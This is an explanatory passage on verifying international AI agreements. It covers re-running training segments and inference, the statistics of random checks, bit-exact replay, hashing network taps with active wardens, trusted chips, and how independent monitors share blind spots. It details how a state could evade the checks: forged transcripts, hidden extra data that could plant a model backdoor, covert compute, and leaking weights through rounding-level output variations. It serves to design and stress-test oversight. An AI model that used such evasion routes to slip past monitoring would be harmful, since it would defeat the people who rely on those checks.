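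Their other defence stops B from choosing data that would steer the model towards weights it already has. B must hash its whole dataset and use the result to generate both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character anywhere in the dataset completely changes both. Random starting weights also prevent B from declaring one long run as several short ones, each beginning where the last stopped.

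Extra data is harder to find. When the researchers secretly added 5 per cent computer code to one segment's data, the memory test did not detect it, because A cannot test for data it doesn't know about. However, the weights had moved suspiciously far, and re-running the segment gave a different result. These checks would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, or small direct edits to the weights. The method also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because B cannot commit to data that doesn't exist yet. Leading developers now rely heavily on this kind of training.

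In 2025, Baker and colleagues still described the defences as rules of thumb that had undergone limited experimental testing and that new attacks might defeat. But B has to commit to its transcript before it knows which tests A will run. Shavit suggests that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. Baker and colleagues add that stored records can be checked again when better tests are invented. A forged transcript would therefore have to pass tests that don't exist yet, which may deter B from forging one even though no single test is proven.

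### How many checks are enough

If one record in a thousand is false, A has a 96 per cent chance of catching B with 3,200 random checks. B escapes only if every check misses, and the chance of that is 0.999^3,200, or about 4 per cent. This is the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − f)^k, with f = 0.001 and k = 3,200.

The formula does not include the total number of answers, because each draw has a one in a thousand chance of hitting a false one whether B served a million answers or a trillion. Checking a large service therefore takes little computing relative to its traffic. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* estimates that repeating 3,200 exchanges of average length takes about one hundred-thousandth of the computing used for a day's traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

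The total does matter if the violation has a fixed size. If ten answers in a billion are forbidden, f is one in a hundred million, and 3,200 checks have a 0.003 per cent chance of catching B. Shavit's chip inspections have the same weakness. For an operator with 100,000 H100s, about 60 inspections a year give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run that exceeds the limit by 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the operator has ten million chips, the same run uses a hundredth of the share of chips it did before, and A needs about 6,000 inspections a year for the same chance of catching it.

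Training is especially vulnerable to this problem because a few decisive segments can change what a model is able to do. If B falsified one segment of a 1,000-segment run, ten random re-runs would find it 1 per cent of the time. To reach the 25 per cent chance of detection that deterred B earlier, A would have to re-run 250 segments, a quarter of the run. If B falsified 100 segments, ten re-runs would find at least one about 65 per cent of the time. Random re-runs are therefore good at catching widespread falsification, but to catch falsification of only a few segments, A has to depend on tests that take little compute and can be run on every segment.

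The formula also assumes that B cannot predict the sample. A must draw it after B has committed to its records, using random numbers that B cannot learn in advance or influence. Finally, each check must detect a false record. If checks detect only one in ten of the false records they examine, the effective share falls from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, and 3,200 checks catch B 27 per cent of the time instead of 96.

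### Why honest re-runs disagree

A check can miss a false record because honest results also vary. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

An AI chip divides long sums among many small units working in parallel. How it divides them depends on the chip model, the software and the batch size, which in inference is the number of requests the chip processes together. Srivastava and colleagues fixed the software version and random seed and switched on every setting meant to make results repeatable, but three types of NVIDIA chip still produced different models. Small differences grow during training because each step starts from the result of the last.

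A therefore has to allow some difference, and it is hard to say how much. If the tolerance is too wide, false records pass. In one earlier experiment that Fang and colleagues discuss, the verifier accepted differences of 10 per cent after 100 training steps. Shorter segments leave less room for error, but B has to store more checkpoints, each of which can take up terabytes.

If the tolerance is too narrow, honest records fail. If just one honest re-run in a thousand falls outside it, an honest B has a 96 per cent chance of failing at least once in 3,200 checks. If B had also falsified one record in a thousand, that chance would be 99.8 per cent. The gap is only 4 percentage points, but given B's incentives in the earlier example, it must be at least 25. A could wait for several failures before accusing anyone, but an honest B would fail about three times on average and a cheating B about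 six, and chance could often account for the difference.

### Making the results match exactly

If honest re-runs gave identical results, A could set the tolerance at zero. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) state in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that nobody can reproduce a trained model bit for bit today, so a checkpoint's hash gives no information about how the developer made it. This is a fair description of normal practice, but experiments have shown exceptions.

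Srivastava and colleagues replicated training exactly across their three types of chip. The trainer and the auditor both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round intermediate results to 32 bits, which removes most of the small discrepancies. Occasionally one chip's result falls just above the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers and the other's falls just below, so the two would round differently. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor copies the choice. Exact replication also lets them identify the step at which a disputed run went wrong. However, the models had only 23 million and 117 million parameters, and they only fine-tuned the larger one (trained an existing model further).

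For inference, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* distinguishes two causes of disagreement between the original run and the re-run. Most differences arise because the re-run used another chip, software version or batch size, and a verifier who knows the original conditions can avoid them. The other cause is a few routines, called atomic operations, that can give a different result each time because parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Standard inference software rarely uses them. With conditions fixed, models from the Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM families gave identical results on repeated runs. Some models with weights compressed to integers, including Kimi-K2-Thinking, did not.

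B would have to record the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and the batch size at every step. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it adds one whole number per step. In an earlier solution, developers rewrote the software so that batch size did not affect the results, but this slowed inference by about 20 per cent. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reports that its newer version slows inference very little.

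The verifier doesn't need the same chips. The paper describes a program that imitates every rounding decision of four NVIDIA chip models on an ordinary processor. In one test of Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, the program matched all 71 million intermediate values in one block of the network. Checking 3,200 average exchanges with a much larger model would occupy about three server processors for a day, or at least 30 once the extra computation for imitating the chips is included. The paper's most demanding case, with ten times as many exchanges and much longer texts, would need about 2,750 by the same calculation.

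So far, the program has reproduced only one small model from beginning to end, with short inputs on one type of chip. On an H100 with a 100-token input (a token is a word or part of one), NVIDIA's unpublished routines caused 38 per cent of the values in one operation to differ. The paper did not test training, which uses atomic operations more often, although DeepSeek avoids them in training too.

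Statistical methods allow for normal variation in results and test whether a difference exceeds it. One of them, DiFR (Karvonen et al., 2025), compares compressed summaries of the model's internal values. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, such methods can limit how much information a prover hides in its outputs but cannot reduce it to zero. The paper also reports, as a ratio, what an approximate comparison can detect when A and B use different chip models. A ratio near 1 means that A could not tell the undeclared change from ordinary hardware differences.

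| Undeclared change | Effect on the results, divided by the effect of using another chip model |
|---|---|
| Compression format of the weights | 26.7 |
| Method of computing attention, a core operation in language models | 10.5 |
| Batch size | 1.08 |
| Number of chips sharing each layer of the model | 0.90 |

An approximate comparison would therefore be enough to show that B had swapped the declared model for a more heavily compressed one. It would not show whether B had added extra requests to each batch, which is one way to run undeclared work beside declared work. An exact comparison can sometimes reveal a false batch size, but when models processed prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, adding other requests to the batch stopped changing the result. The content of those requests never changed the result. To learn what else was in the batch, A would need B to record whole batches or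 would need evidence from another channel.

### What a match leaves open

A perfect match shows that the declared inputs produce the declared outputs, but B may still have run something else on other chips or at other times. Baker and colleagues also warn that B could overstate how much computing a job took, for instance by declaring it twice. The re-run would confirm the result both times, and the second declaration would account for chip-hours that B used for something else. They suggest looking for duplicates and checking the code for calculations that serve no purpose. Comparing the declared work with the chips' power use and running time also leaves less room for undeclared work, within the limits Kimpson and colleagues found.

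A match doesn't prove that the work was lawful or safe, so A also has to examine the transcript. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this as a great strength of partial re-running, because the operator hands over the entire transcript and the verifier can check almost any property of the run, including its data and the model's design. A could then test the finished model for dangerous abilities. But the method from Choi and colleagues cannot detect small additions of data, which might be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

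The hardest thing to establish is that no other transcript fits. If B could find a harmless dataset that led to the same weights as the forbidden one, every segment would pass and A would approve a training run that never happened. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore asks for proof that the transcript is the only feasible one. Fang and colleagues show that a general guarantee depends on unsolved problems in learning theory. Tying the starting weights and data order to the dataset's hash makes a second transcript much harder to construct, and Choi and colleagues give reasons, though not a proof, to think that the search would be hopeless in practice. A should treat a match as strong evidence if B committed to its data before training, and as much weaker evidence if B produced the transcript afterwards.

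### Where the re-run takes place

Recomputation requires the weights, data and code, so its location decides who could steal them and who could falsify the result.

| Location | What B has to trust | What A has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A's own data centre | A, with all of B's secrets | Its own chips and staff |
| A secure processor in B's data centre | The processor, to release only the verdict | The processor's maker, and its resistance to an owner who can open it |
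| A cluster that both sides guard | Its own guards | Its own chips and operators, in a building that B's guards surround |

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model whose weights they may not see. During training, the company sends the customer hashes of intermediate results. The customer later chooses a block to check, which can cover a few layers of the model over a few training steps. A secure processor on the company's side recomputes the block and returns only a pass or fail result. Because each block is small, the processor never has to hold the whole model.

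The design still uses a tolerance for rounding differences, and Jin and colleagues exclude attacks on the processor. A business customer may accept that exclusion, since a cloud company would risk its reputation by breaking into its own machines for the sake of one client. A has less reason to accept it, because B has a state's resources and unlimited time alone with the processor.

The cluster avoids this by giving each side control of what it cares about most. In Baker and colleagues' version, A supplies, secures and operates the computers, while B controls everything that leaves the building. B can cut the cluster off from outside networks, block radio signals, search the operators on their way out and limit how much information they take with them. Bribery remains a risk, but B already faces it in its own data centres. In both Shavit's version and the neutral data centre that Harack describes,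 only the results of the check leave the building.

A party can believe a jointly guarded cluster's result only if a large amount of hardware and software, called the trusted computing base, works correctly. To repeat B's training closely, A may need the same kind of chip as B, even though A objects to chips that B's engineers designed. A could translate B's code to run on its own chips, but then the rounding would differ. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip in full takes about 10,000 times as much computing. The program in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* needs much less computing because it imitates only the arithmetic. For inference on NVIDIA chips, A could therefore replace B's kind of chip with ordinary processors from a supplier it trusts. Repeating training would still require AI chips, and A would need at least 1,000 of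 them to finish ten segments of B's run in two months.

Exact results also help when there are several verifiers. If A and C each re-run the same segment on their own equipment and allow a tolerance, they may reach opposite verdicts on a borderline case, and B can blame the noise. If the numbers must match exactly, any disagreement between A and C means one of them made a mistake or is lying. Both still rely on records that B supplied, so a false record that fooled one could fool the other too.

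## Recording data-centre traffic without a commonly trusted chip

Recomputation tests records that B supplies, so A would like its own evidence of what those records should contain. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that could provide this evidence by hashing the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. But the gateway would read all of B's traffic, including its customers' questions, so B would not accept one from A that might pass this on. If B supplied the gateway instead, it might produce false hashes, so A would not accept it.

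In the gateway, only one side needs to trust each processor, because the other side can see everything that processor sends. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft that MIRI published in June to invite criticism, extends the idea to the rest of the process, up to the verdict. Together, the gateway and the overview form the most developed design for parties that trust no common chip, but nobody has built the full system.

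### How the gateway records a request

Suppose a shipping company asks B's weather model for a forecast. The question arrives encrypted, and B's servers decrypt it before passing it to the AI chips. The gateway sits just behind that point, on every cable that links the chips to the outside world. It handles the request like this:

1. A component called an active warden rewrites the parts of each packet (the small units in which networks carry data) that have spare room for a hidden message. It also sends packets on at a fixed pace, so that their timing carries no message.
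2. A processor that A relies on hashes the contents of the packets in groups. It does not interpret them, and it has no record of where one answer ends and the next begins.
3. The hashes leave on a fibre of their own. A splitter on that fibre, made by fusing two strands of glass so that the light divides between them, gives B a copy of everything A's processor sends.
4. B hashes its own copy of the traffic and compares. If the strings match, A's processor has sent the correct hashes and no other data.
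5. The hashes pass through a relay that B controls, which turns the light into an electrical signal and back again and sets its own timing. This removes anything A's processor might have hidden in the timing or in the light itself. Another splitter returns a copy of the relay's output to A's processor, which can confirm that B has not altered a hash.
6. Both sides store the hashes and note when they arrived. B keeps the full records, together with a manifest, which is a list of what each hash covers.

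The manifest matters because a hash can cover parts of several answers. Suppose each packet carries one token and each hash covers 150 packets. If the forecast has 120 tokens and the next customer's answer has 70, the first hash covers the whole forecast and the first 30 tokens of the other answer. To account for that hash, B has to produce both. Covering more packets with each hash leaves fewer hashes to store, but each check requires more computation. With one hash a month, A would have to repeat a month's work to check it.

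Very small groups would expose B's customers' data, because short records are easy to guess from their hashes and a language model's vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could recover a meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing about 100 packets together.

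### Random numbers that neither side controls

Some of the values the warden rewrites must be unpredictable, because an outsider who guessed them might take over a customer's connection. The warden therefore can't use fixed values. It also can't take random numbers from just one side, because that side could choose numbers that encode a message.

The two sides make the numbers jointly. Each side's device picks a string of bits and gives the other a commitment to it. After both commitments have been exchanged, the two sides reveal their strings. The result has a 0 wherever the strings agree and a 1 wherever they differ, so if A picked 0110 and B picked 1010, the result is 1100. If either side picked at random, the result is random, whatever the other side did. Without the commitments, the side that revealed second could choose its string to produce any result it wanted.

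The devices prepare these numbers in bulk and use them in strict order, which avoids delaying the traffic. Neither side has to trust the warden, because both can read its output through splitters and check that it put the right number in each place.

### How a verifier checks a stored record

Weeks later, A picks the hash that covers the forecast as one of its random samples. It sends the request into an isolated room in B's data centre over a one-way link. The link has only a laser at A's end and only a light sensor at the other, so no answer can come back along it. B then supplies the records that should produce the hash, the matching part of the manifest, and the settings needed to repeat the work.

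The room contains at least three small clusters: one that A trusts, one that B trusts, and one that a third party trusts. They have different suppliers, hardware and software, and all receive the same inputs. Each cluster hashes B's records and compares the result with the stored hash. It then reassembles the question and answer from the packets, runs the model again, and compares the new answer with the recorded one. Finally, it checks whether the work complied with the agreement, for example whether the model was on the approved list.

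The clusters compare their verdicts, and a verdict leaves the room only if they agree. It is sent through splitters and a relay like the gateway's, so B can check that it contains no secrets. If the forecast passes, A may learn only that the hash it asked about is in order.

In Cankaya's design, three results stop the process early:

- B can't produce the records, or they don't match the hash. B has failed the check.
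- The records match, but running the model again gives a different answer. B may have declared the wrong settings or the wrong work, or the equipment may have failed.
- The clusters disagree. No verdict leaves the room, and the parties have to investigate under rules that the draft leaves to them.

Even a disagreement gives A a little information. A could make its cluster fail as a one-bit signal, for example to show whether a certain word appears in B's data. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate before becoming suspicious.

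Rerunning a large model at a useful speed takes AI chips, which are too complex for A to vet. Cankaya proposes pairing each AI chip with a small, simple computer that A does trust. The simple computer holds B's recorded answer and gives the AI chip only the question. With no answer to copy, the chip has to do the calculation. A could then use the same kind of chip as B, even one that B's engineers designed. However, the questions also come from B, and the protection would fail if they could carry a hint to such a chip. A would still do better with another maker's chips if it can get them.

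### What each part protects

| Part | Whom it protects | From what | How the parties check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active warden and joint random numbers | A | Hidden messages from B's chips to the outside | Both read its output through splitters |
| Hash processor | A | Records that B changes later | B recomputes the hashes |
| Relay | B | Hidden messages from A's processor | A compares what went in with what came out |
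| One-way link into the room | B | Secrets that leave by the link | B watches the link through splitters, and both inspect its parts |
| Separate clusters in the room | Both | A false verdict, or one that carries secrets | Each side relies on its own cluster |
| Guards, walls and inspected wiring | Both | Any route around the other parts | Both sides send inspectors |

A and B no longer need a chip that both trust, but they still need to agree on the splitters, one-way links, wiring and building. These are easier to agree on because they contain no logic that could hide a function. An inspector can examine a simple splitter under a microscope. If the parts are easy to swap, either side can remove one without warning and take it to a laboratory.

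Each side still has to trust its own chips. Under Cankaya's strict standard, a party should trust only processors that it made and assembled at home. The simple computers and hash processors don't need the most advanced factories, so the United States and China could probably meet the standard. A third state, C, might have no chip factories, in which case its cluster in the room would depend on somebody else's.

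### The argument against a mutually trusted chip

A single chip that both sides trusted would make most of this equipment unnecessary. Cankaya recommends that researchers give such chips a much lower priority, at least where the chip is an AI accelerator or a general-purpose processor. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. **Both rivals would have to be satisfied that the chip has no hidden function.** B has to know that it won't leak secrets, and A has to know that it won't report falsely.
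2. **Nobody can prove that a complex chip has no hidden function.** Researchers have built a malicious circuit by changing only the traces of other elements that control how silicon conducts. They added no components and left the layout as it was, and even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change. Ilhan and colleagues (2026), whose survey of chip manufacturing Cankaya and colleagues cite, conclude that no single checking technique is enough against a highly capable state.
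3. **The chip's surroundings raise the same problem.** To read a fibre, a device needs a receiver that turns light into bits, and this receiver contains a sophisticated processor of its own.
4. **Long experience is discouraging.** Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and by Cankaya's account they failed at anything beyond extremely simple chips.
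5. **There is an alternative.** If each side can check the other's outputs, neither has to trust the other's chips.

Nuclear warhead inspection is a close parallel. Inspectors wanted to confirm that an object was a real warhead, but its radiation could reveal its design. One American system, CIVET, analysed the detector's data with jointly developed software on simple hardware and showed the inspectors only whether the object had passed. Another, TRIS, used custom hardware for a single operation on a compressed radiation reading. Repeating the work of a language model is far more complicated than either task. Still, the lack of success so far doesn't prove that success is impossible.

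### The case for trusted chips

An on-chip design such as a FlexHEG processor reads the work as the AI chip does it and could detect covert compute whose results never leave the building, whereas the gateway records only what crosses the boundary. A chip that signs its own records also does not need a guarded building around it, which would help if B's chips were spread over many small sites.

Demanding proof that a chip is clean may also be too strict. Cankaya assumes a covert adversary, one that a reasonable chance of detection would deter. By the same logic, a chip from B could be useful to A if B believed that a planted back door had a 25 per cent chance of being found. Inspecting more chips does little to raise that chance, because a back door in the design is in every chip, and inspectors who can't recognise it in one won't recognise it in the others. Random checks can find one false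 record in a thousand because that record differs from the rest. If inspectors do find a back door, B can call it an ordinary bug.

Open, vetted hardware answers part of this objection. If A and B design a chip together and publish the plans, engineers on both sides can check the design for back doors, although the factory could still add one. Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) reduce that risk because the buyer loads the circuit onto them after delivery, so an attacker at the factory can't know in advance what the chip will do. Air-defence networks already use specially secured FPGAs. Cankaya and colleagues accept that transparent designs and supply chains could make components trustworthy to both sides, and would welcome them as an additional layer.

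A hashing device would be much easier to vet jointly than an AI chip, because hashing is a simple task. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that twelve hashing circuits, enough for about 410 gigabits a second, would fill 13 per cent of an FPGA that costs about $4,000. The argument against relying on a mutually trusted AI chip is strong today, particularly for states that want an agreement soon. New chips would take years to develop and spread, whereas the gateway can go into existing data centres.

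### What the design assumes

The gateway protects A only if no data can get around it. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of everyone who enters the data centre and the devices they touch, radio signals and sound from B's servers, the cabling of A's equipment, and the perimeter. A's sensors would send A only an alarm. Inspectors would also check random samples of the optical parts, the sensors and any tamper-evident seals.

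The aim is to hold hidden physical channels below a few kilobits a second, which Cankaya considers much more realistic than eliminating them. That limit would keep a model's weights inside, since a one-terabyte model would take more than 250 years to leave at one kilobit a second. But the same channel could carry nearly 60 tokens of text a second, which is faster than people read, so B might still run a forbidden model in the building and send out its answers. To detect that, A would need evidence about the computing itself, such as power readings or an account of how the declared work filled the chips' time.

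The most serious known gap is in the answers that B is allowed to send. If re-runs tolerate rounding differences, B can vary its model's output slightly and use those variations to send a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token, based on an experiment by Rinberg and colleagues (2025). At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out the terabyte model in under three days. This assumes that every chip is serving customers at full speed and that B controls every answer. Exact re-runs would close most of the gap, so the gateway depends heavily on the progress in exact replay described earlier.

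The room needs stricter protection against leaks than the rest of the building, because A's own programmable computers process B's weights and customer data there, and even a few leaked bits could matter. But the room may need only three racks, so B can guard it far more closely than a whole data centre. Putting such a room in every data centre would create more places where a leak could start. Sharing one room between data centres would reduce that number, but B would have to send its secrets there.

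Training is harder to cover than inference. A few hundred chips can serve a model as a self-contained group, with only questions, answers and ordinary files crossing the group's boundary. In training, thousands of chips exchange huge amounts of data with one another, so either the boundary must surround the whole cluster or A must tap the much faster links inside it. Cankaya reports in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that suitable splitters are sold in volume, but that it is still unsettled whether they would work on the links between AI chips.

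A mismatched hash is a clear alarm, although faulty equipment can also cause a mismatch. Whether an answer helped somebody do something forbidden is a matter of judgement, and Cankaya expects AI programs to make many of these judgements inside the room. If these programs often flag lawful answers, A may learn to dismiss the alarms, and B could hide real violations among the false ones. Cankaya calls for tests of typical false alarms and an agreed procedure for deciding whether error or malice was to blame, but does not specify the procedure.

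### What it would cost

Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept the system only if it costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Storage appears to cost less than 1 per cent. Cankaya and colleagues consider 100,000 chips that together produce 200 million tokens a second, each sent in its own packet of about 200 bytes. In a year, B would have to store 1,260 petabytes of records, which would fill 45,000 hard drives and cost about 22.5 million euros. A would store up to 200 petabytes of hashes. Compression and larger packets could reduce both amounts by a factor of a hundred or more.

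This estimate covers only answers to customers. Data centres also send out software, files and control messages, and Cankaya lists the real mix of traffic as an open question. If total traffic were a hundred times the volume of the answers and B had to keep all of it in the same wasteful format, the drives would cost over 2 billion euros. B could avoid much of that cost by storing only what it can't regenerate, but it would then have to make its network software behave identically every time.

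Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the room. Such a proof shows A that B ran the declared computation without revealing anything else about it, so none of A's computers would have to touch B's data. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens, or about 108 proofs a day. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could prove almost 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day. If every proof succeeded, A could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of that day's requests were false. But the proofs work with whole numbers and don't reproduce the rounding of a real AI chip, so they can't yet show that B's answer was exactly right. A would still need the taps to know which answers B had sent.

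### What exists so far

Many of the components are already in use elsewhere. The German stock exchange used 60 FPGA-based devices to copy and timestamp the traffic on its trading network. Researchers at Rice University built an active warden from a programmable switch, but they designed it for an owner who trusted the switch. According to Cankaya, nobody has yet built an active warden directly into an FPGA's circuits, though that design would probably suit a treaty better.

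The combination remains largely untested. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation that handled 39 megabits a second, while the data centre in their storage estimate would send about 320 gigabits a second, roughly 8,000 times as much. They argue that commercial hardware already reaches such speeds and that a small demonstration would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. They also call for security specialists to attack the design.

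Work on prototypes has begun. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, included taps and recomputation in *AI 2040: Plan A*, its proposal for how the United States and China could slow AI development. *Fides*, an open-source program, simulates a hashing tap for inference, which lets developers test the procedure but provides little evidence about the security of real devices. According to its documentation, Amodo Design, a hardware company developing the taps, divided the necessary engineering into 17 projects and rated only four as active. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the proposal, estimates that the monitoring technology will take one to two years to develop. Its author recommended grants for groups building it. Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months of deciding to, so most of the development would have to happen before an agreement.

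*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets a high bar for such prototypes. It asks what would make checks on inference slow down covert training substantially, and names three measures, any one of which could be enough:

- Evidence that accounts for more than 95 per cent of the chips' computation. The gateway doesn't provide this, because it records traffic rather than computing.
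- Re-runs that cut the hidden capacity of the answers below 0.01 per cent. The 0.1 bits per token in Cankaya and colleagues' estimate is about half a per cent of what a token can carry. If the two percentages measure the same thing, the capacity has to fall by another factor of 50.
- Memory wipes every few minutes. In a wipe, A fills the chips' memory with random data and demands pieces of it back against the clock, which leaves no space for a hidden program. Cankaya estimates that one wipe of a group's working memory would take tens of minutes, and a wipe of its drives would take hours.

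According to the essay, no known prototype reaches any of these thresholds. Exact replay is probably the closest, since experiments have already reproduced some models' answers without rounding differences. The wipes would have to become many times faster, and even then B's chips could do little other work between them.

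## Independent monitors and common failures

The isolated room in Cankaya's design has three clusters from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one is unlikely to affect the others. Each network tap would ideally also combine several very simple devices from different supply chains, which hash the same traffic and check one another's results. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to whole methods of verification and lists ten, from satellite images to chips that report their own use. None is foolproof, but Wasil and colleagues suggest combining them, as in the Swiss cheese model, so that the strengths of some could cover the weaknesses of others.

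Combining monitors works only if they miss different things. Customs records and financial monitoring, two of the proposed methods, both mainly detect purchases and shipments of hardware, so neither would help much with chips that B bought years before the agreement.

### Three meanings of independence

Two monitors' misses are statistically independent if learning that one monitor missed a violation doesn't change the chance that the other missed it. In symbols, pr(X | Y) = pr(X), where X and Y are the two misses and the bar means "given that". The chance that both miss is then the product of their separate miss rates.

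People also call monitors independent when they have different owners, staff and budgets, or when they gather evidence by different methods. Each kind of independence can exist without the others:

- **Independent misses only.** One laboratory tests 1,000 of B's records on Monday and another 1,000 on Tuesday, using the same test but fresh random numbers. For any given share of false records, a miss on Monday gives no information about Tuesday, provided that the test recognises a false record when it meets one.
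- **Separate organisations only.** Like the five laboratories that relied on one faulty meter, A and C can each analyse B's power readings with their own staff and both miss the covert compute.
- **Different methods only.** One agency searches for hidden data centres in satellite images and in electricity records. A site with 1,000 H100s has ordinary cooling equipment and draws little power, so the agency misses it both ways.

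In the last example, the two methods share no equipment, but they miss the same sites because small sites are hard to find with either method.

Negotiators can check contracts and designs to see whether monitors belong to separate organisations and use different methods. But multiplying the monitors' miss rates is justified only if their misses are statistically independent, and establishing that requires data on what they missed.

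### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose A, C and a neutral agency each monitor B and catch 80 per cent of violations each. If their misses are independent, the probability that all three miss a violation is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, so together they catch 99.2 per cent.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of violations are of a kind that none of the three can see, while each still catches 80 per cent overall. Each monitor's 20 per cent of misses then consists of the shared 5 per cent and another 15 per cent of its own. Among the 95 per cent of violations that are visible at all, each monitor misses 15/95, or 15.8 per cent. If those misses are independent, the three together catch

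0.95 × (1 − 0.158³) = 94.6 per cent.

Together, the monitors now miss 5.4 per cent of violations, nearly seven times as many as before, although each one still catches the same share on its own. A fourth monitor of the same kind raises the share caught to 94.9 per cent, and adding more cannot raise it above 95 per cent.

Improving all three monitors from 80 to 90 per cent raises the share of violations caught to only 95.0 per cent. Halving their shared blind spot while leaving each monitor at 80 per cent raises it to 96.9 per cent. Adding a fourth monitor that catches only half of all violations, but whose misses are unrelated to the others', raises it to 97.3 per cent.

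In reliability engineering, a common-cause failure is a single fault that disables several channels. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) describes the standard measure, the beta factor, as the probability that when one channel fails, a common cause disables the others too. Here the beta factor is 25 per cent, because the shared blind spot accounts for 5 of the 20 percentage points in each monitor's miss rate.

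### False alarms and the size of the quorum

Suppose each monitor also raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of weeks. Three monitors over 52 weeks have 156 chances to do so, so the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.99^156, or 79 per cent. A can reduce this probability by setting a quorum, the number of monitors that must agree before a finding counts.

| Quorum | Violations caught, independent misses | Violations caught, 5% shared blind spot | Chance of a false finding in a year |
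|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99.2% | 94.6% | 79% |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 88.6% | 1.5% |
| All three | 51.2% | 56.7% | 0.005% |

Requiring two of three monitors to agree lowers detection by almost 10 percentage points, but it makes a false finding about fifty times less likely. The shared blind spot also matters less, because this rule already misses many violations that only one monitor detects. When all three must agree, the blind spot slightly raises detection, because monitors that miss the same violations also tend to detect the same ones.

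The quorum with the highest detection rate can be a weaker deterrent if it also produces many false accusations. In the earlier example, B gained 10 billion dollars from cheating and lost 40 billion if accused, so deterring B required an accusation to be at least 25 percentage points more likely when it cheated than when it was honest. If A accuses B on any single alarm, it accuses a cheating B 99.8 per cent of the time and an honest B 79 per cent of the time, and the gap of 21 points is too small to deter B. With a quorum of two, the rates are about 90 and 1.5 per cent, a gap of 88 points.

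A could also investigate every alarm and require the quorum only for accusations. That would mean investigating one or two false alarms a year at one site, and about 156 a year at a hundred sites. Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every technical bug as a deliberate violation, and points to the overconfident intelligence on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction.

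Extra monitors can improve both figures. With five monitors and a quorum of two, A would catch 99.3 per cent of violations and make a false finding in 5 per cent of years. These figures again assume that the monitors err independently. With the shared blind spot, the five would catch 94.7 per cent of violations.

False alarms can have common causes too, and voting removes only the errors that monitors make separately. Suppose that half of each monitor's false alarms come from events such as power cuts, which set off all three at once. Two monitors would then agree on a false alarm in about 23 per cent of years instead of 1.5 per cent.

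### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write separate programs for the same task, the programs run on the same inputs, and the system uses the majority's output. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its wing flaps and disconnected the system if they disagreed. Some supporters argued that because two teams were unlikely to make the same mistake, each program could be less reliable than a single program would have to be.

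Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether programs written separately to the same specification fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine, each wrote a program from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The programs had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, each program ran on one million randomly generated cases between May and September 1984. Knight and Leveson compared each program's 241 outputs per case with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

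Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and in the researchers' preliminary analysis every common fault involved programs from both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

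The cosine problem came partly from a routine that all the programmers used to compare numbers at limited precision. The organisers had supplied it because small rounding differences had looked like failures in an earlier experiment. The routine prevented these false alarms, but the lower precision also made the cosine error more likely to matter. A and C would face a similar trade-off if they agreed on one tolerance for comparing their re-runs.

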